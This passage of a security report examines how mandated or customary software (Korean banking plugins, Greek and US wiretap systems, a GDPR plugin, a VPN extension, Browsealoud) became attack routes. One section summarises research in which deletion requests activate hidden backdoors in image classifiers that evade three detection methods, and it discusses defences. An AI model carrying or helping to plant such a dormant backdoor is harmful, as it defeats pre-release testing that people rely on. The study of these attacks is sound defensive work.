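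North Korean hackers were already attacking such programs before the study began. Yun and colleagues write that the attacks compromised 61 institutions and over 10 million computers in 2023. The 10 million figure appears to be a mistake. According to Korean press reports of the police findings, the vulnerable program was installed on 10 million computers, and the hackers had broken into about 200. South Korean and British agencies described a related attack in November 2023, in which hackers placed malicious code on a news website to infect visitors who had another of the programs.

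Repairs were slow even after the researchers met with suppliers and two government agencies in early 2024. The study's abstract describes all 19 flaws as patched, but a table in the paper lists many as only mitigated. Suppliers acknowledged the keystroke flaw but kept the feature behind it because banks' websites relied on it. A full repair would have required each bank to change its own site as well. One supplier responded to a report by blocking only the address used in the researchers' demonstration, which would not have stopped attackers using a different address.

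Customers also got different versions depending on which institution they used. Among nine institutions that distributed one of the programs, the oldest version dated from February 2019 and the newest from August 2023. Someone who installed the program from an insurance company with an old version would get software that was years out of date.

The inspection of 48 volunteers' computers suggests that these programs accumulate. Two people had none, while one had 24. The seven programs the researchers tested accounted for fewer than half of the installations.

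Other governments have tried similar mandates. China withdrew its mandate for a content filter called Green Dam in 2009 because of security flaws. Technology companies opposed Kazakhstan's attempt in 2019 to have citizens install a government root certificate.

### The Athens affair

Phone companies install wiretap functions for the police, but in Greece unknown people used them before the police did. In 2004 and 2005, they listened to the mobile phones of the prime minister, several ministers, the mayor of Athens and about 100 other Vodafone Greece customers. *The Athens Affair*, by Prevelakis and Spinellis, reconstructs the operation from parliamentary testimony and technical records.

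Vodafone connected calls through computers called switches, made by the Swedish company Ericsson. Ericsson's wiretap system had two parts. The part inside the switch copied calls and sent the copies to the police. The other part was a management program where staff entered each court order. Auditors could compare the active taps with the orders, and a tap without a matching order would be a strong sign of abuse.

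Vodafone had not bought the management program, but an upgrade in early 2003 installed the part that copies calls in its switches. The company now had the means to tap calls, but not the program normally used to control the taps or a list of court orders to compare them with.

In August 2004, days before the Athens Olympics opened, the intruders installed their own software in three switches. They added a fourth in October. Their software used the copying function directly and sent the copied calls to prepaid phones. It kept the list of tapped numbers in its own part of the switch's memory and hid from the commands technicians would use to look for it. A normal audit might therefore have missed the taps even if Vodafone had owned the management program.

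In January 2005, a faulty update by the intruders stopped some text messages from getting through, and Vodafone asked Ericsson for help. Ericsson's investigators studied stored copies of the switch's memory and found the tapped numbers, then the hidden software, which was equivalent to about 6,500 lines of code.

Vodafone removed the software on 8 March 2005, within days of hearing about it. The removal protected its customers but warned the intruders before the police could locate the phones receiving the calls. Vodafone later erased some access logs during an upgrade and destroyed visitor books under its normal retention policy. The Greek communications privacy authority fined the company €76 million.

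Prevelakis and Spinellis could not say who was behind the taps or whether an insider had helped. In 2015 the Greek press reported an arrest warrant for a former US embassy official, but no public trial has tested the accusation.

The Athens affair involved a hijacked component, because outsiders had altered Ericsson's product. The copying function was there by custom, since a Greek decree on interception procedures took effect only on 10 March 2005, two days after Vodafone had removed the intruders' software. Ericsson sold switches in many countries and probably found it easier to include the function in a standard release than to make a separate version for each. One country's legal requirement can therefore put a dormant function into networks elsewhere.

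### Salt Typhoon and the US wiretap law

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA) requires US phone companies to be able to carry out authorised wiretaps. They must be able to intercept a particular customer's communications, identify who is calling whom, and deliver both to the government unobtrusively, while protecting everyone else's privacy. In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, extended the requirement to broadband and many internet phone providers. Companies may choose their own technical design.

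In autumn 2024, news broke that a Chinese group known as Salt Typhoon had hacked several of these companies. Nextgov's *It's time to rethink how wiretaps work after Chinese hack, experts say* cites an early Wall Street Journal report that the hackers had entered the networks of AT&T, Verizon and Lumen, and had possibly been inside systems for court-ordered wiretaps for months.

The FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2024) issued the main official statement on 13 November, describing what investigators had found so far. The hackers had stolen customers' call records and compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. They had also copied some of the information that US law enforcement had requested under court orders.

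That last finding is close to the press reports but weaker. The FBI and CISA confirmed that wiretap-related information was stolen but did not state that the hackers had entered the wiretap systems, and a company may also keep such information elsewhere. The privacy group EPIC (2025) went further, writing that the hack succeeded by exploiting the system CALEA required. Nextgov's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers* (2026) also reports that investigators concluded the breach included such systems, but it does not name the investigators or cite a document.

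EPIC's version is hard to reconcile with the FCC's *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems From Cybersecurity Threats* (2025), according to which the hackers got in through publicly known vulnerabilities and other avoidable weaknesses. The public evidence shows that they took wiretap data, but not that CALEA was their way in. Salt Typhoon is therefore best labelled as a case of exploitable flaws in networks that contained a legally required function.

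In the same document, issued in November 2025 under new leadership, the FCC withdrew the government's main regulatory response. In January 2025, just before the change of administration, it had ruled that CALEA obliges phone companies to secure their networks against unlawful interception. It had said they were unlikely to meet that obligation without basic precautions such as changing default passwords and requiring a second proof of identity at login.

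The FCC argued that the relevant section of CALEA covers only interception at a company's switching premises, not security throughout its network, and that the agency had to adopt formal rules before enforcing such a duty. It also called the ruling vague and preferred to rely on measures companies had voluntarily agreed to, including faster repairs and tighter access controls. Gomez (2025), in *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*, drew the opposite lesson from the hack, which she said showed that companies have few incentives to fix such weaknesses.

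The legal argument may be sound, but the practical one is weaker. If hackers got in through known and avoidable weaknesses, basic precautions were missing. US phone companies must have the wiretap function, but much of the work of protecting the network around it is voluntary. A bipartisan bill introduced in September 2026 would set out best practices and provide for independent certification, but would not make either compulsory (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Senators propose voluntary telecom security framework after Salt Typhoon hacks*).

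*US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) describes a June 2022 study that warned of "major structural vulnerabilities" in US phone networks. CISA commissioned the study and kept it from the public for four years. Senator Ron Wyden argues that publishing it in 2022 would have given Congress time to impose security standards and prevent the hack.

That seems optimistic. One weakness the study cited was SS7, an old system phone networks use to exchange information about calls. Two former officials told Gallagher that the hackers had not used it to get in, although one said it had helped with early reconnaissance. Two years after the hack became public, senators were still proposing voluntary standards.

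In February 2026 the FBI found intruders in one of its surveillance systems. The system held records of whom the targets of investigations had contacted, but not the content of their calls. People familiar with the matter told Nextgov that the breach exposed targets' phone numbers. The FBI confirmed that the intruders got in through a third party. Insurance Journal's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026) cites an earlier notice to Congress that said they used the infrastructure of an internet provider's vendor.

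The Wall Street Journal reported a suspected link to China, but the Justice Department's notice to Congress named no culprit. Too little is public to say which kind of case this was. The FBI's database is not a required feature of anyone's software, but it holds information collected under legal surveillance powers, and securing the phone companies alone would not protect it.

### Arguments over wiretap mandates

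In the 1990s the FBI argued that the traditional method of attaching equipment to a suspect's line was failing on digital phone networks. Without a mandate, a judge could approve a wiretap that no one could carry out. Supporters can also point out that a court-approved tap targets a particular person, unlike bulk surveillance. John Ackerly, a former White House technology official, told Nextgov that most requests were meant to keep people safe, and called for clearer and stricter security standards.

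Critics reply that better standards can't remove the basic problem. Schneier (2024), in *China Possibly Hacking US “Lawful Access” Backdoor*, repeats security experts' long-standing objection that the technology cannot distinguish a legitimate user from an intruder. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Nextgov, says that hostile states systematically target wiretap systems. A wiretap function is an attractive target partly because, as the law intends, it copies calls without the customer noticing, which is also what an intruder wants to do.

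The disagreement depends partly on what hackers could steal if there were no mandate. Salt Typhoon took call records, which phone companies keep for their own purposes, so repealing CALEA would not have protected them. But the wiretap data can reveal whom the government is watching, and a foreign intelligence service could use it to learn which of its agents are under suspicion and which contacts to drop. Any system that manages wiretaps needs a list of targets, and a mandate ensures that many companies hold part of it.

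The Athens case also complicates the argument against mandates. The intruders needed only a switch that contained the wiretap function, whether or not Greek law required it. A requirement to install the management program and audit every tap might have made their work harder, though their software was designed to avoid that kind of check.

End-to-end encryption, which only the people in a conversation can undo, would protect calls and messages even inside a compromised network. EPIC notes that the FBI recommended that Americans use it for messages after Salt Typhoon. Prevelakis and Spinellis had pointed out years earlier that such encryption makes legal wiretaps very difficult, so the FBI was recommending protection against foreign spies that would also obstruct its own investigators.

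Tax and banking mandates are easier to separate from their risks than wiretap mandates are. A government can require electronic tax returns without dictating which program people use, and a bank can guard against fraud without installing software outside the browser's sandbox. But a wiretap function exists to give access to other people's calls.

### What the requirement contributed

| Case | Kind | Required by | How the problem came to light |
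|---|---|---|---|
| GoldenSpy and GoldenHelper | Probably planted functions; hijacking not ruled out | A bank, which cited the law | A customer paid for a security search |
| M.E.Doc | Hijacked component | Custom; the law required only electronic filing | NotPetya disabled computers |
| Korean banking programs | Exploitable flaws and a side effect | Law until 2015, then banks | North Korean attacks and outside research |
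| Athens affair | Hijacked component | Custom; a standard upgrade included it | Text messages failed |
| Salt Typhoon | Exploitable flaws in phone networks | Law, for the wiretap function | Not fully public |

Only GoldenSpy and GoldenHelper closely fit the idea of a requirement as cover for sabotage. Even with GoldenSpy, the required product installed the hidden program separately from the code that calculated taxes, so a reviewer who read only the tax functions would have found nothing wrong.

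In the Korean and Ukrainian cases, the requirement mainly helped attackers by putting the same few programs on a large share of a country's computers, which made a single flaw or break-in worth far more effort. In South Korea, it also made the programs harder to repair, because a supplier could not remove a dangerous feature while banks depended on it. Both problems can arise even when reviewers are careful.

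## Privacy tools and data deletion requests

Privacy tools are supposed to keep personal data from people who should not have it, but most have to read the data to do so.

### What privacy law asks of software

The EU's GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, sets duties for organisations but leaves them to choose the software that carries those duties out. An organisation needs a legal ground for using personal data, and the most familiar one is consent. Consent must be specific, informed and freely given, and as easy to withdraw as to give. A website that relies on consent therefore needs a way to record who agreed to what, and to stop using a person's data when they withdraw it. The law also limits what an organisation may do with data it already has. For example, a shop that collects an address to deliver a parcel can't pass it to an advertiser for an unrelated purpose.

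Article 17 gives people a right to have their data erased in certain circumstances, including when the organisation no longer needs the data, when the person withdraws the consent on which its use depended, and when the organisation had no right to use it. There are exceptions, so an insurance company could keep the file on a customer's knee operation while it needs the file to defend a legal claim, but it might have to delete the customer's conversation with its chatbot.

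The company normally has a month to respond, and can take two more if the requests are complex or numerous. It may ask for proof of identity if it has reasonable doubts about who is asking, and it may refuse requests that are clearly unfounded or excessive.

### Why a privacy tool needs access

To delete that conversation, a tool must find it in the application's database, the gateway's records and the log store, and have permission to erase it from each. A tool with that access could also copy the data or erase someone else's. The filter that masks names in a chatbot's questions poses a similar risk, as does a consent banner, which has to run before the advertising scripts it is meant to hold back.

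Some designs need less access. If a company encrypts each customer's records with a separate key, it can erase them by destroying the key, without reading the records. A tool that does need to read data may not need to send it anywhere. For example, a program that warns people when they type a phone number into a chatbot can run entirely on their own computer. Users can't easily tell whether it does. A browser extension with permission to read a page can usually also send what it reads to its maker.

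### WP GDPR Compliance

WordPress is free software that runs a large share of the world's websites, and site owners add features to it with plugins. WP GDPR Compliance, made by the Amsterdam firm Van Ons, was a plugin that helped them comply with the new law. According to WP Tavern's *WP GDPR Compliance Plugin Patches Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2018), it added consent boxes to contact forms, shops and comment sections. It also gave visitors a page where they could request the data a site held about them and ask the owner to delete it. More than 100,000 sites used it.

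The WP GDPR Compliance plugin handled visitors' privacy requests and the owner's changes to its settings through the same WordPress function. Wordfence's *Privilege Escalation Flaw In WP GDPR Compliance Plugin Exploited In The Wild* (2018) explains that the plugin did not check whether the person changing a setting had permission. It also did not limit changes to its own settings, so a stranger could change settings for the whole site. Attackers used the flaw to give themselves administrator accounts, which they could use to install malicious code that let them return later.

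Staff of the WordPress plugin directory received a report of the flaw on 6 November 2018 and temporarily removed the plugin. Van Ons released a repaired version within 24 hours. It also asked the staff to push the repair to every site, but they said this was not an option. Sites therefore stayed vulnerable until their owners updated them, and several owners commented on Wordfence's report that they had updated too late.

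Tenable's *New WordPress Privilege Escalation Flaw In WP GDPR Compliance Plugin* reports that a web search on 12 November for one sign of attack, an altered site address, found about 7,600 affected sites. That count leaves out sites where attackers only added an account. The attacks may have started before anyone reported the flaw. One site owner found a malicious file dated 15 October, although a single file date is weak evidence.

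This was an exploitable flaw, and nothing suggests that Van Ons left it there deliberately. The law required many site owners to honour access and deletion requests, but using this plugin to do so was only customary. WordPress had added its own tools for exporting and erasing personal data in May 2018, and a small site could have handled requests by email. The plugin's description included a warning that installing it did not guarantee compliance.

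Missing permission checks are easy to overlook in any code, as the Chromium OS reviews showed. In WP GDPR Compliance, someone who read only the code for the consent box and the deletion form would have missed the problem, because it was in the code that saved settings. The repaired version let the plugin change only its own settings, and only for users with the right to change them. Applying this principle of least privilege from the start would have prevented the attacks.

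### Urban VPN's "AI protection"

Urban VPN Proxy is a free browser extension that hides a user's location by sending web traffic through another computer. In December 2025, Koi Security, which sells software that detects risky extensions, reported that the extension had been copying users' conversations with AI chatbots for five months. Koi found it by scanning for extensions that could read such conversations and send them elsewhere.

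The extension's maker, Urban Cyber Security, advertised a feature called "AI protection". It checked what users typed into chatbots for personal data such as email addresses, looked for suspicious links in the answers, and displayed warnings. These checks require reading the conversation, but Koi found that the extension also sent the conversation to the company's servers, including the user's questions, the chatbot's answers, timestamps, and the name of the AI model.

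The collection ran independently of the protection and continued even when users turned off the warnings or disconnected the VPN. There was no setting to stop it. Koi advised users to uninstall the extension.

Koi found the same code in three other products from the company, which brought the total to just over 8 million users.

| Extension | Users on Chrome | Users on Edge |
|---|---|---|
| Urban VPN Proxy | 6,000,000 | 1,323,622 |
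| 1ClickVPN Proxy | 600,000 | 36,459 |
| Urban Browser Guard | 40,000 | 12,624 |
| Urban Ad Blocker | 10,000 | 6,476 |

These figures count installations. As Antipov notes in *Бесплатный VPN с двойным дном* (2026), a Russian news report, nobody has publicly established how many people lost conversations. The code affected only users of the targeted chatbots, which included ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

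#### The July update and what users were told

The collection began with version 5.5.0, released on 9 July 2025. Chrome and Edge update extensions automatically, so people who had installed a VPN months or years earlier received the new code.

Urban VPN had revised its privacy policy two weeks before the update. The Hacker News' *Featured Chrome Browser Extension* (2025) quotes the new version, which says the company collects prompts and the chatbot's output. It says the company tries to filter out personal details but "cannot fully guarantee the removal of all sensitive or personal information". According to the policy, BiScience, an affiliated company that analyses advertising and online behaviour, receives raw browsing data and turns it into insights for commercial use. Tom's Guide's *This VPN is harvesting your AI conversations* also cites a statement in the policy that the company disclosed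 prompts "for marketing analytics purposes".

People who installed the extension after the update also saw a consent screen, but existing users never did. Malwarebytes' *Chrome extension slurps up AI chats after users installed it for privacy* (2025) reproduces the screen's wording, which lists "ChatAI communication" between the user's network connection and "security signals". Koi adds that the screen presented the data collection as necessary for protection and did not let users refuse it while accepting the VPN. The extension's page in Chrome's store mentioned web history and website content but not chatbots. On that page, the company also declared that it did not sell data to third parties outside "approved use cases".

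Malwarebytes, which sells a competing VPN, says the collection was technically disclosed but so far outside users' expectations that most would never knowingly agree to it. That seems fair, since a careful reader of the privacy policy could have learned that the company collected conversations, but only by looking for a reason to distrust a product that promised privacy.

#### The store badges

Urban VPN Proxy had a "Featured" badge in both stores, as did all the sister products except Urban Ad Blocker on Edge. Google says its staff must review an extension before it gets the badge. Koi concludes that Google's reviewers either did not examine the code that copied conversations or saw it and did not object. The reviewers may instead have last examined the extension by hand before the July update, in which case the badge was based on code that users were no longer running.

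Google's rules forbid developers to sell user data to data brokers, but they allow some uses of browsing data that a product needs for its stated purpose. According to The Hacker News, an anonymous researcher accused BiScience and its partners in January 2025, months before the update, of building features that appeared to need browsing history so that they could claim this exception. If true, this closely resembles using a required feature as cover, except that the developers chose the feature themselves. However, the accusation concerned browsing history, and nobody has shown that Urban Cyber Security created AI protection for the same reason.

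#### What the company and the stores did

Urban VPN had not replied to Infosecurity Magazine when *Urban VPN Proxy Accused of Harvesting AI Chat Conversations* appeared. Urban VPN later published a response on its website in which, according to Antipov, it denied collecting conversations covertly.

By 18 December 2025, three days after Koi's report, all four extensions were gone from Chrome's store. Google had removed their badges the day before, but neither Google nor the company confirmed who had removed the extensions. Microsoft also withdrew its badges, and the Edge versions were gone by 23 December. Removing an extension from a store does not by itself delete it from browsers where it is already installed.

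The company stayed in business. In 2026 it launched a faster connection method for its phone apps, according to Tom's Guide's *Urban VPN has released its own in-house protocol*. On 25 November 2026, TechRadar's *Urban VPN under legal scrutiny* reported that lawyers were looking into claims on behalf of users in California. A Californian filed a proposed class action in federal court on 3 December, accusing the company of intercepting conversations and profiting from them. No court has ruled on the claims, and the public does not know how much data the company passed on or on what terms.

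Based on Koi's evidence, this was a planted function, because the maker added behaviour that few users would have known about. It was also data exfiltration if users had not given permission. The company and its critics disagree about whether the consent screen and privacy policy amounted to permission.

The case shows how a privacy label can lend trust. The promise of AI protection gave users a reason to accept an extension that read their conversations, and the badge suggested that someone competent had checked it. Turning the protection off and seeing whether the extension still sent anything would probably have been enough to expose the data collection. No law required the protection, so the case can't show that people examine legally required code less closely.

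### Deleting someone from a trained model

Deleting a customer's record from a company's training data does not change a model already trained on it, so the record's influence remains. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, in response to many examples at once, and no parameter corresponds to a single person.

Machine unlearning removes the influence of chosen training data from a model. Researchers judge it by comparing the result with a model that was never trained on that data. Let D be the full training data, F the part to forget, and A the training method. Because training involves chance, A can produce different models from the same data, some more likely than others. Unlearning is exact if the resulting model has the same probability distribution as A(D \ F), the model produced by training from scratch on everything except F.

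Retraining the model without F would achieve this, but it takes a lot of computation. SISA reduces the work by dividing the data into shards, training a separate model on each, and combining their outputs by vote. To delete a record, the company retrains only the model trained on it. With ten shards of equal size, that involves at most a tenth of the data. SISA also saves copies of each model during training, so retraining can start from the last copy made before the record was used. These copies take up storage, and training each model on less data can make it less accurate. Other methods adjust the finished model to cancel the estimated effect of F instead of retraining it. They are faster but may leave traces of the data in the model.

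Researchers usually cite erasure rights as the reason for machine unlearning. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Machine Unlearning for Backdoor Attacks in Deep Learning System*, write that laws such as the GDPR require it. The law is less clear. Article 17 of the GDPR covers personal data and does not mention models. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous and that regulators could order a company to erase a model it had developed unlawfully. That doesn't settle whether a single customer's request obliges a company to retrain a model.

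Some companies filter personal information out of a model's answers, which hides it without changing the model. In 2024 the privacy group noyb complained that OpenAI would not correct a false birth date that ChatGPT gave for a public figure, and said the company had offered only to filter certain answers.

### How a deletion can change a model's security

Companies usually test a model before they release it. If they later remove training data, they have a different model, and the earlier test results may no longer apply.

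Zhang and colleagues showed that an attacker could use data deletion requests to activate a backdoor in a model. In their experiments, the attacker contributed training data, waited until the model had passed its tests, and then asked for some of the data to be deleted. Afterwards the model still classified ordinary inputs correctly, but gave the attacker's chosen answer whenever an input contained a certain signal. A model's behaviour depends on all its training data together, so removing some can bring out behaviour that was not apparent before.

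*ReVeil* (Alam, Lamri and Maniatakos, 2025) and *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) later reached the same result under different assumptions.

| Study | Models and data | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Neural network classifiers on four standard datasets | Contribute a small share of the data and request deletions, without knowing the other data or the model's design |
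| Alam and colleagues | ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 on GTSRB, EfficientNetB0 on CIFAR-100, WideResNet50 on Tiny-ImageNet | The same, without any access to the model before the attack |
| Zhao and colleagues | Image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10 | Delete only records they submitted themselves, and practise on stand-in models |

The datasets are standard collections of small labelled pictures. GTSRB, for instance, contains German traffic signs.

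Alam and colleagues found that before any deletion, the signal produced the attacker's answer 17 to 19 percent of the time on CIFAR-10 and 5 to 9 percent of the time on the traffic signs. In models with an ordinary, active backdoor, it did so 90 to 100 percent of the time. Three published detection methods failed to detect anything wrong with the models before deletion. After the deletion, the signal's success rate was high again.

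Zhang and colleagues got their result even when they retrained the model from scratch on the remaining data, which is the most thorough form of unlearning, so careless unlearning was not the cause.

The assumed attacker has also become more realistic. According to Alam and colleagues, the first attack of this type required full access to the model's internals, which few outsiders have. Their own attacker needs only to get data into the training set and have some of it removed later. They give the example of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that trains its models on pictures from the public web and does not let the public use them. They did not attack Clearview or test their method on faces.

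#### How realistic the assumptions are

The attack works only if a company accepts training data from strangers, tracks who contributed what, and unlearns data on request. Many companies do not do all three. For example, a company that only filters its output leaves the model unchanged, so a deletion request does not affect the model's security.

The law is also less useful to attackers than the papers suggest. People can use Article 17 only to erase personal data about themselves, so it gives nobody the right to erase a picture of a traffic sign. An attacker would need to contribute personal data, such as photos of their own face, or find a company that lets contributors withdraw any kind of data. Zhao and colleagues come closest to real conditions because they let attackers delete only their own contributions. They criticise an earlier method because it required deleting records the attacker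 had not submitted, which a company could prevent by checking who supplied them.

None of the three papers reports a real attack of this kind, and it is unknown whether one has happened. Such an attack would count as a hijacked component.

It is also unknown whether the result holds for large language models. All three papers tested classifiers, which choose one label from a fixed list. Language models produce open-ended text and learn from far more data, so an attacker's contribution might make up a much smaller share. The companies that run them may also have trouble identifying who supplied a given piece of text, which they need to know to honour a request to unlearn it.

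### Defences and what they cost

The most direct defence is to treat every deletion as a new release and test the model again. The backdoor is active by then, so a detection method that found nothing the first time is more likely to find it. The company can also inspect the model's weights for signs of a backdoor. But Zhang and colleagues point out that one common group of detection methods already needs a lot of computing power, and running them after every deletion multiplies that amount. Another group works only if the tester already knows something about the signal.

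A failed test also creates a legal problem. A company would normally undo a bad software update by restoring the previous version, but here that version is still influenced by data the company has agreed to erase. The company may have to take the model offline until it has a safe replacement.

Zhang and colleagues instead developed two methods that examine the deletion requests, using the model's output to judge whether the data to be deleted looks suspicious. The methods were effective in their experiments, but less so when the company used SISA, which companies may adopt to save money. However, SISA also made the attack harder, because dividing the data into more shards greatly increased the amount of data the attacker had to contribute.

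Handling deletion requests in batches reduces both retraining and testing. If k requests fall at random on a model with S shards of equal size, the expected number of shards that need retraining is S(1 − (1 − 1/S)ᵏ). With 10 shards and 30 requests, the company would retrain about 9.6 shards on average and test the result once. If it handled the requests one at a time, it would retrain a shard 30 times and need 30 rounds of tests. Batching also prevents an attacker from making a series of small deletions between tests.

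The GDPR's one-month deadline leaves some room for delay, but the law also requires erasure "without undue delay", so a company can't assume it may wait the full month. Meanwhile, the data of people who have asked for deletion would remain in the model. Limiting the number of requests is riskier. A company can verify requesters' identities and check that the data is theirs, but it can't refuse a valid request because it has already received too many that week. An attacker could also get around a limit by spreading requests over several accounts.

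The remaining option is to retrain the model from clean data. The company has to drop everything the attacker contributed, or go back to data whose origin it can verify, because removing only the records named in deletion requests leaves the attacker's other contributions in place. This means discarding material from honest people, perhaps a great deal if the attacker used many accounts, and paying for a full training run. Retraining a small image classifier may take a few hours on one machine, but training the largest language models costs tens of millions of dollars or more.

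## Accessibility code on websites and in AI agents

Accessibility tools have to read what is on the screen. Many public bodies get them from outside suppliers, whose code runs in the browser of everyone who visits those bodies' websites.

### Who has to make websites accessible

Most accessibility rules for websites draw on the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), an international standard. It asks, for example, for text descriptions of pictures and for pages that work without a mouse. In late 2026 the main duties are these:

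| Place | Public bodies | Private firms |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Web Accessibility Directive: websites since September 2020, apps since June 2021 | European Accessibility Act: since 28 June 2025 for online shops, banking, e-books and some other services; the smallest service firms are exempt |
| UK | Public sector accessibility regulations, in force since September 2018 | Equality Act 2010 in Great Britain: reasonable adjustments for disabled customers, with no fixed web standard |
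| US | Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) rule for state and local government: from 26 April 2027 for populations of 50,000 or more, from 26 April 2028 for smaller ones and special districts | The ADA's general ban on discrimination, with no fixed web standard |

The Department of Justice's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) moved both US compliance dates back by a year, four days before the first would have taken effect. The department said it had overestimated the staff and technology available to public bodies. Disability groups had opposed any delay, arguing that the rule had already gone through 14 years of consultation. Sims's *Extended ADA Title II deadline demands a focus on procurement* (2026) treats the new dates as firm and describes the timeline as tight. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *DOJ Extends Title II ADA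 Web Accessibility Rule Compliance Deadlines* (2026) mentions a US web rule for private businesses only as a future possibility.

The complaints behind the delay help explain why public bodies buy ready-made tools. A federal office that speaks for small organisations told the government that small local authorities lack staff with the necessary technical skills. A schools association feared that the original deadlines would lead to "rapid, procedural box-checking". A council in that position can paste one line of code into its web pages, and a supplier's script will add an accessibility tool to each page. The supplier maintains the script, so the council doesn't have to update it.

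A script of this kind does not guarantee compliance. In 2025 accessiBe, which sells one, agreed to pay $1 million to settle a US Federal Trade Commission complaint that it had overstated its product's ability to make any website meet WCAG.

### Browsealoud

On 11 February 2018, a friend of the British security consultant Scott Helme visited the website of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's privacy regulator. The friend's antivirus program warned that the page was running a cryptocurrency miner, a program that uses a computer's processor to earn digital money. In *5 years on*, Helme describes tracing the miner to Browsealoud, a plugin from the British company Texthelp that reads web pages aloud.

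Someone had altered one file on Texthelp's servers. Visitors' browsers fetched and ran that file on every site with Browsealoud, so the miner reached all of those sites without anyone breaking into them. Report URI's *The ICO Cryptojacking Attack*, a case study by Helme's own company, counts 4,275 sites. They included the US federal courts, British health services and the Victorian parliament in Australia. Whisper Lab's *Canadian Government Get Cryptojacked* adds more than 200 Canadian sites, including public libraries and school boards.

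Browsealoud kept reading pages aloud. A visitor might have noticed a slow computer or a noisy fan, and the mining stopped when they closed the page. The attackers earned about $24, according to the podcast that accompanies *Government websites hijacked by cryptomining plugin* (Cluley, 2018). Texthelp said that no customer data had been lost. The attackers could have used the same access to steal passwords but chose not to.

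#### How long it lasted

Accounts of the attack's length differ. Texthelp said it lasted four hours, while Security Affairs reported roughly seven, between 03:00 and 11:45 UTC. That range is closer to nine hours. It comes from The Register's *UK ICO, USCourts.gov... Thousands of websites hijacked by hidden crypto-mining code*, which said someone had added the miner at an unknown moment between those times, not that the attack lasted that long.

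| Time on 11 February (UTC) | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 05:22 | An archived copy of the file is clean | Helme |
| 11:14 | The attack begins | Texthelp |
| 11:26 | An archived copy contains the miner | Helme |
| By 16:00 | The file is offline | The Register |

If the miner started at 11:14, as Texthelp says, it ran for at most 4 hours and 46 minutes, which fits the company's figure. But Texthelp is the only source for that starting time. The archived copies show that the file changed at some point in a six-hour period, so on that evidence alone the miner could have run for more than ten hours.

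It is also unclear who caught the attack. Texthelp's technical chief, Martin McKay, credited the company's automated tests, which he said ran continuously. If so, it is odd that the file was not removed for about four hours. During that time, Helme made the attack public.

Texthelp's repair took effect immediately. McKay told iTnews (*Australian govt sites hijacked by crypto coin miner*) that taking the file offline removed Browsealoud from every customer's site without the customers doing anything. The attack had spread so fast because changes to the file reached every site in the same way. The company kept the service off for two more days, and people who relied on it had to do without it.

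#### What the law contributed

Attackers hijacked the Browsealoud component. Dark Reading's *Attackers Use Infected Plug-In to Install Cryptomining Tool on Over 4200 Websites* reports that Helme said it was unclear how they got in, and The Register did not rule out a rogue insider.

Cluley attributes Browsealoud's popularity among public bodies to their legal duty to make information accessible. That is probably right, but the duty did not require the plugin, which was a customary way of responding to it. Under WCAG, a page should work with the screen reader a blind visitor already has, and the site does not need to provide its own text-to-speech. The UK's public sector accessibility regulations also came into force only seven months after the attack.

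As with M.E.Doc in Ukraine, the accessibility duty helped one supplier reach many important targets. There is no sign that it made anyone inspect the code less carefully. Even a customer who had read every line before adopting the plugin would have been affected, because the file changed afterwards.

### Checking a script's fingerprint

Browsers already had a defence against this kind of attack, called subresource integrity. The site's owner approves one version of a script and stores its fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file's contents, in the web page. When the browser downloads the script, it calculates the fingerprint of the downloaded file and runs the file only if the two fingerprints match. Changing a single character produces a different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to create a second file with the same one.

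Browsers would have blocked the altered version from the start on any site that had stored the clean file's fingerprint. Visitors would have lost the read-aloud button, but the rest of the page would have worked. Helme told The Register that none of the affected sites seemed to use this check.

A content security policy, which lists the addresses a page may load code from and send data to, could also have kept the miner from loading the rest of its code from an outside service or reporting back to it. The policy is a weaker defence against a hijacked supplier, because the supplier's own address has to be on the list.

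#### Why frequent updates get in the way

The fingerprint check blocks every change, including legitimate ones. Wordfence's *Cryptomining Supply Chain Attack Hits Government Websites* (2018) explains that if a supplier fixes a bug and publishes the new file at the old address, the script stops loading until the site's owner stores a new fingerprint. A supplier can avoid this by giving each version its own address. According to Helme, Texthelp resisted doing so because it would have had to support old versions.

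Many scripts change too often for fixed fingerprints. *The More Things Change, the More They Stay the Same* (So, Ferdman and Nikiforakis, 2023) reports on daily visits to 44,503 websites over 77 days, which recorded nearly six million third-party scripts. Of the scripts seen every day, 27 percent never changed and 16 percent changed daily. About 31 percent of the sites used at least one script that changed every day, and 98 percent used at least one that changed during the study. These two figures are the paper's lower and upper limits on the share of sites that would struggle to protect themselves with fingerprints alone.

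Updates are only part of the reason these scripts change daily. Some suppliers generate a slightly different file for each browser or request. When the researchers requested the daily-changing scripts again, only 18 percent consistently came back the same.

In a 2024 survey of the web, Vanderlinden reported that 23 percent of desktop sites used the check. But sites that use it often apply it to very little. On a day that So and colleagues examined closely, the average site with the check applied it fully to about one outside supplier and left 15 without any protection.

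Browsealoud itself later adopted an ineffective version of the check. Since about mid-2020, its first file has fetched the main script's fingerprint from Texthelp's server and compared it with the script, but an attacker who controls the server can change both. So and colleagues found this arrangement on the websites of the City University of New York and the Swedish town of Borlänge. Helme guesses that Texthelp wanted to keep updating the plugin without asking customers to edit their pages.

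#### Signatures instead of fingerprints

WICG's draft specification *Signature-based Integrity* describes a newer method that lets suppliers update their scripts. The supplier signs each version of a script with a secret key. The web page stores the matching public key, which stays the same across versions, and the browser runs any file with a valid signature.

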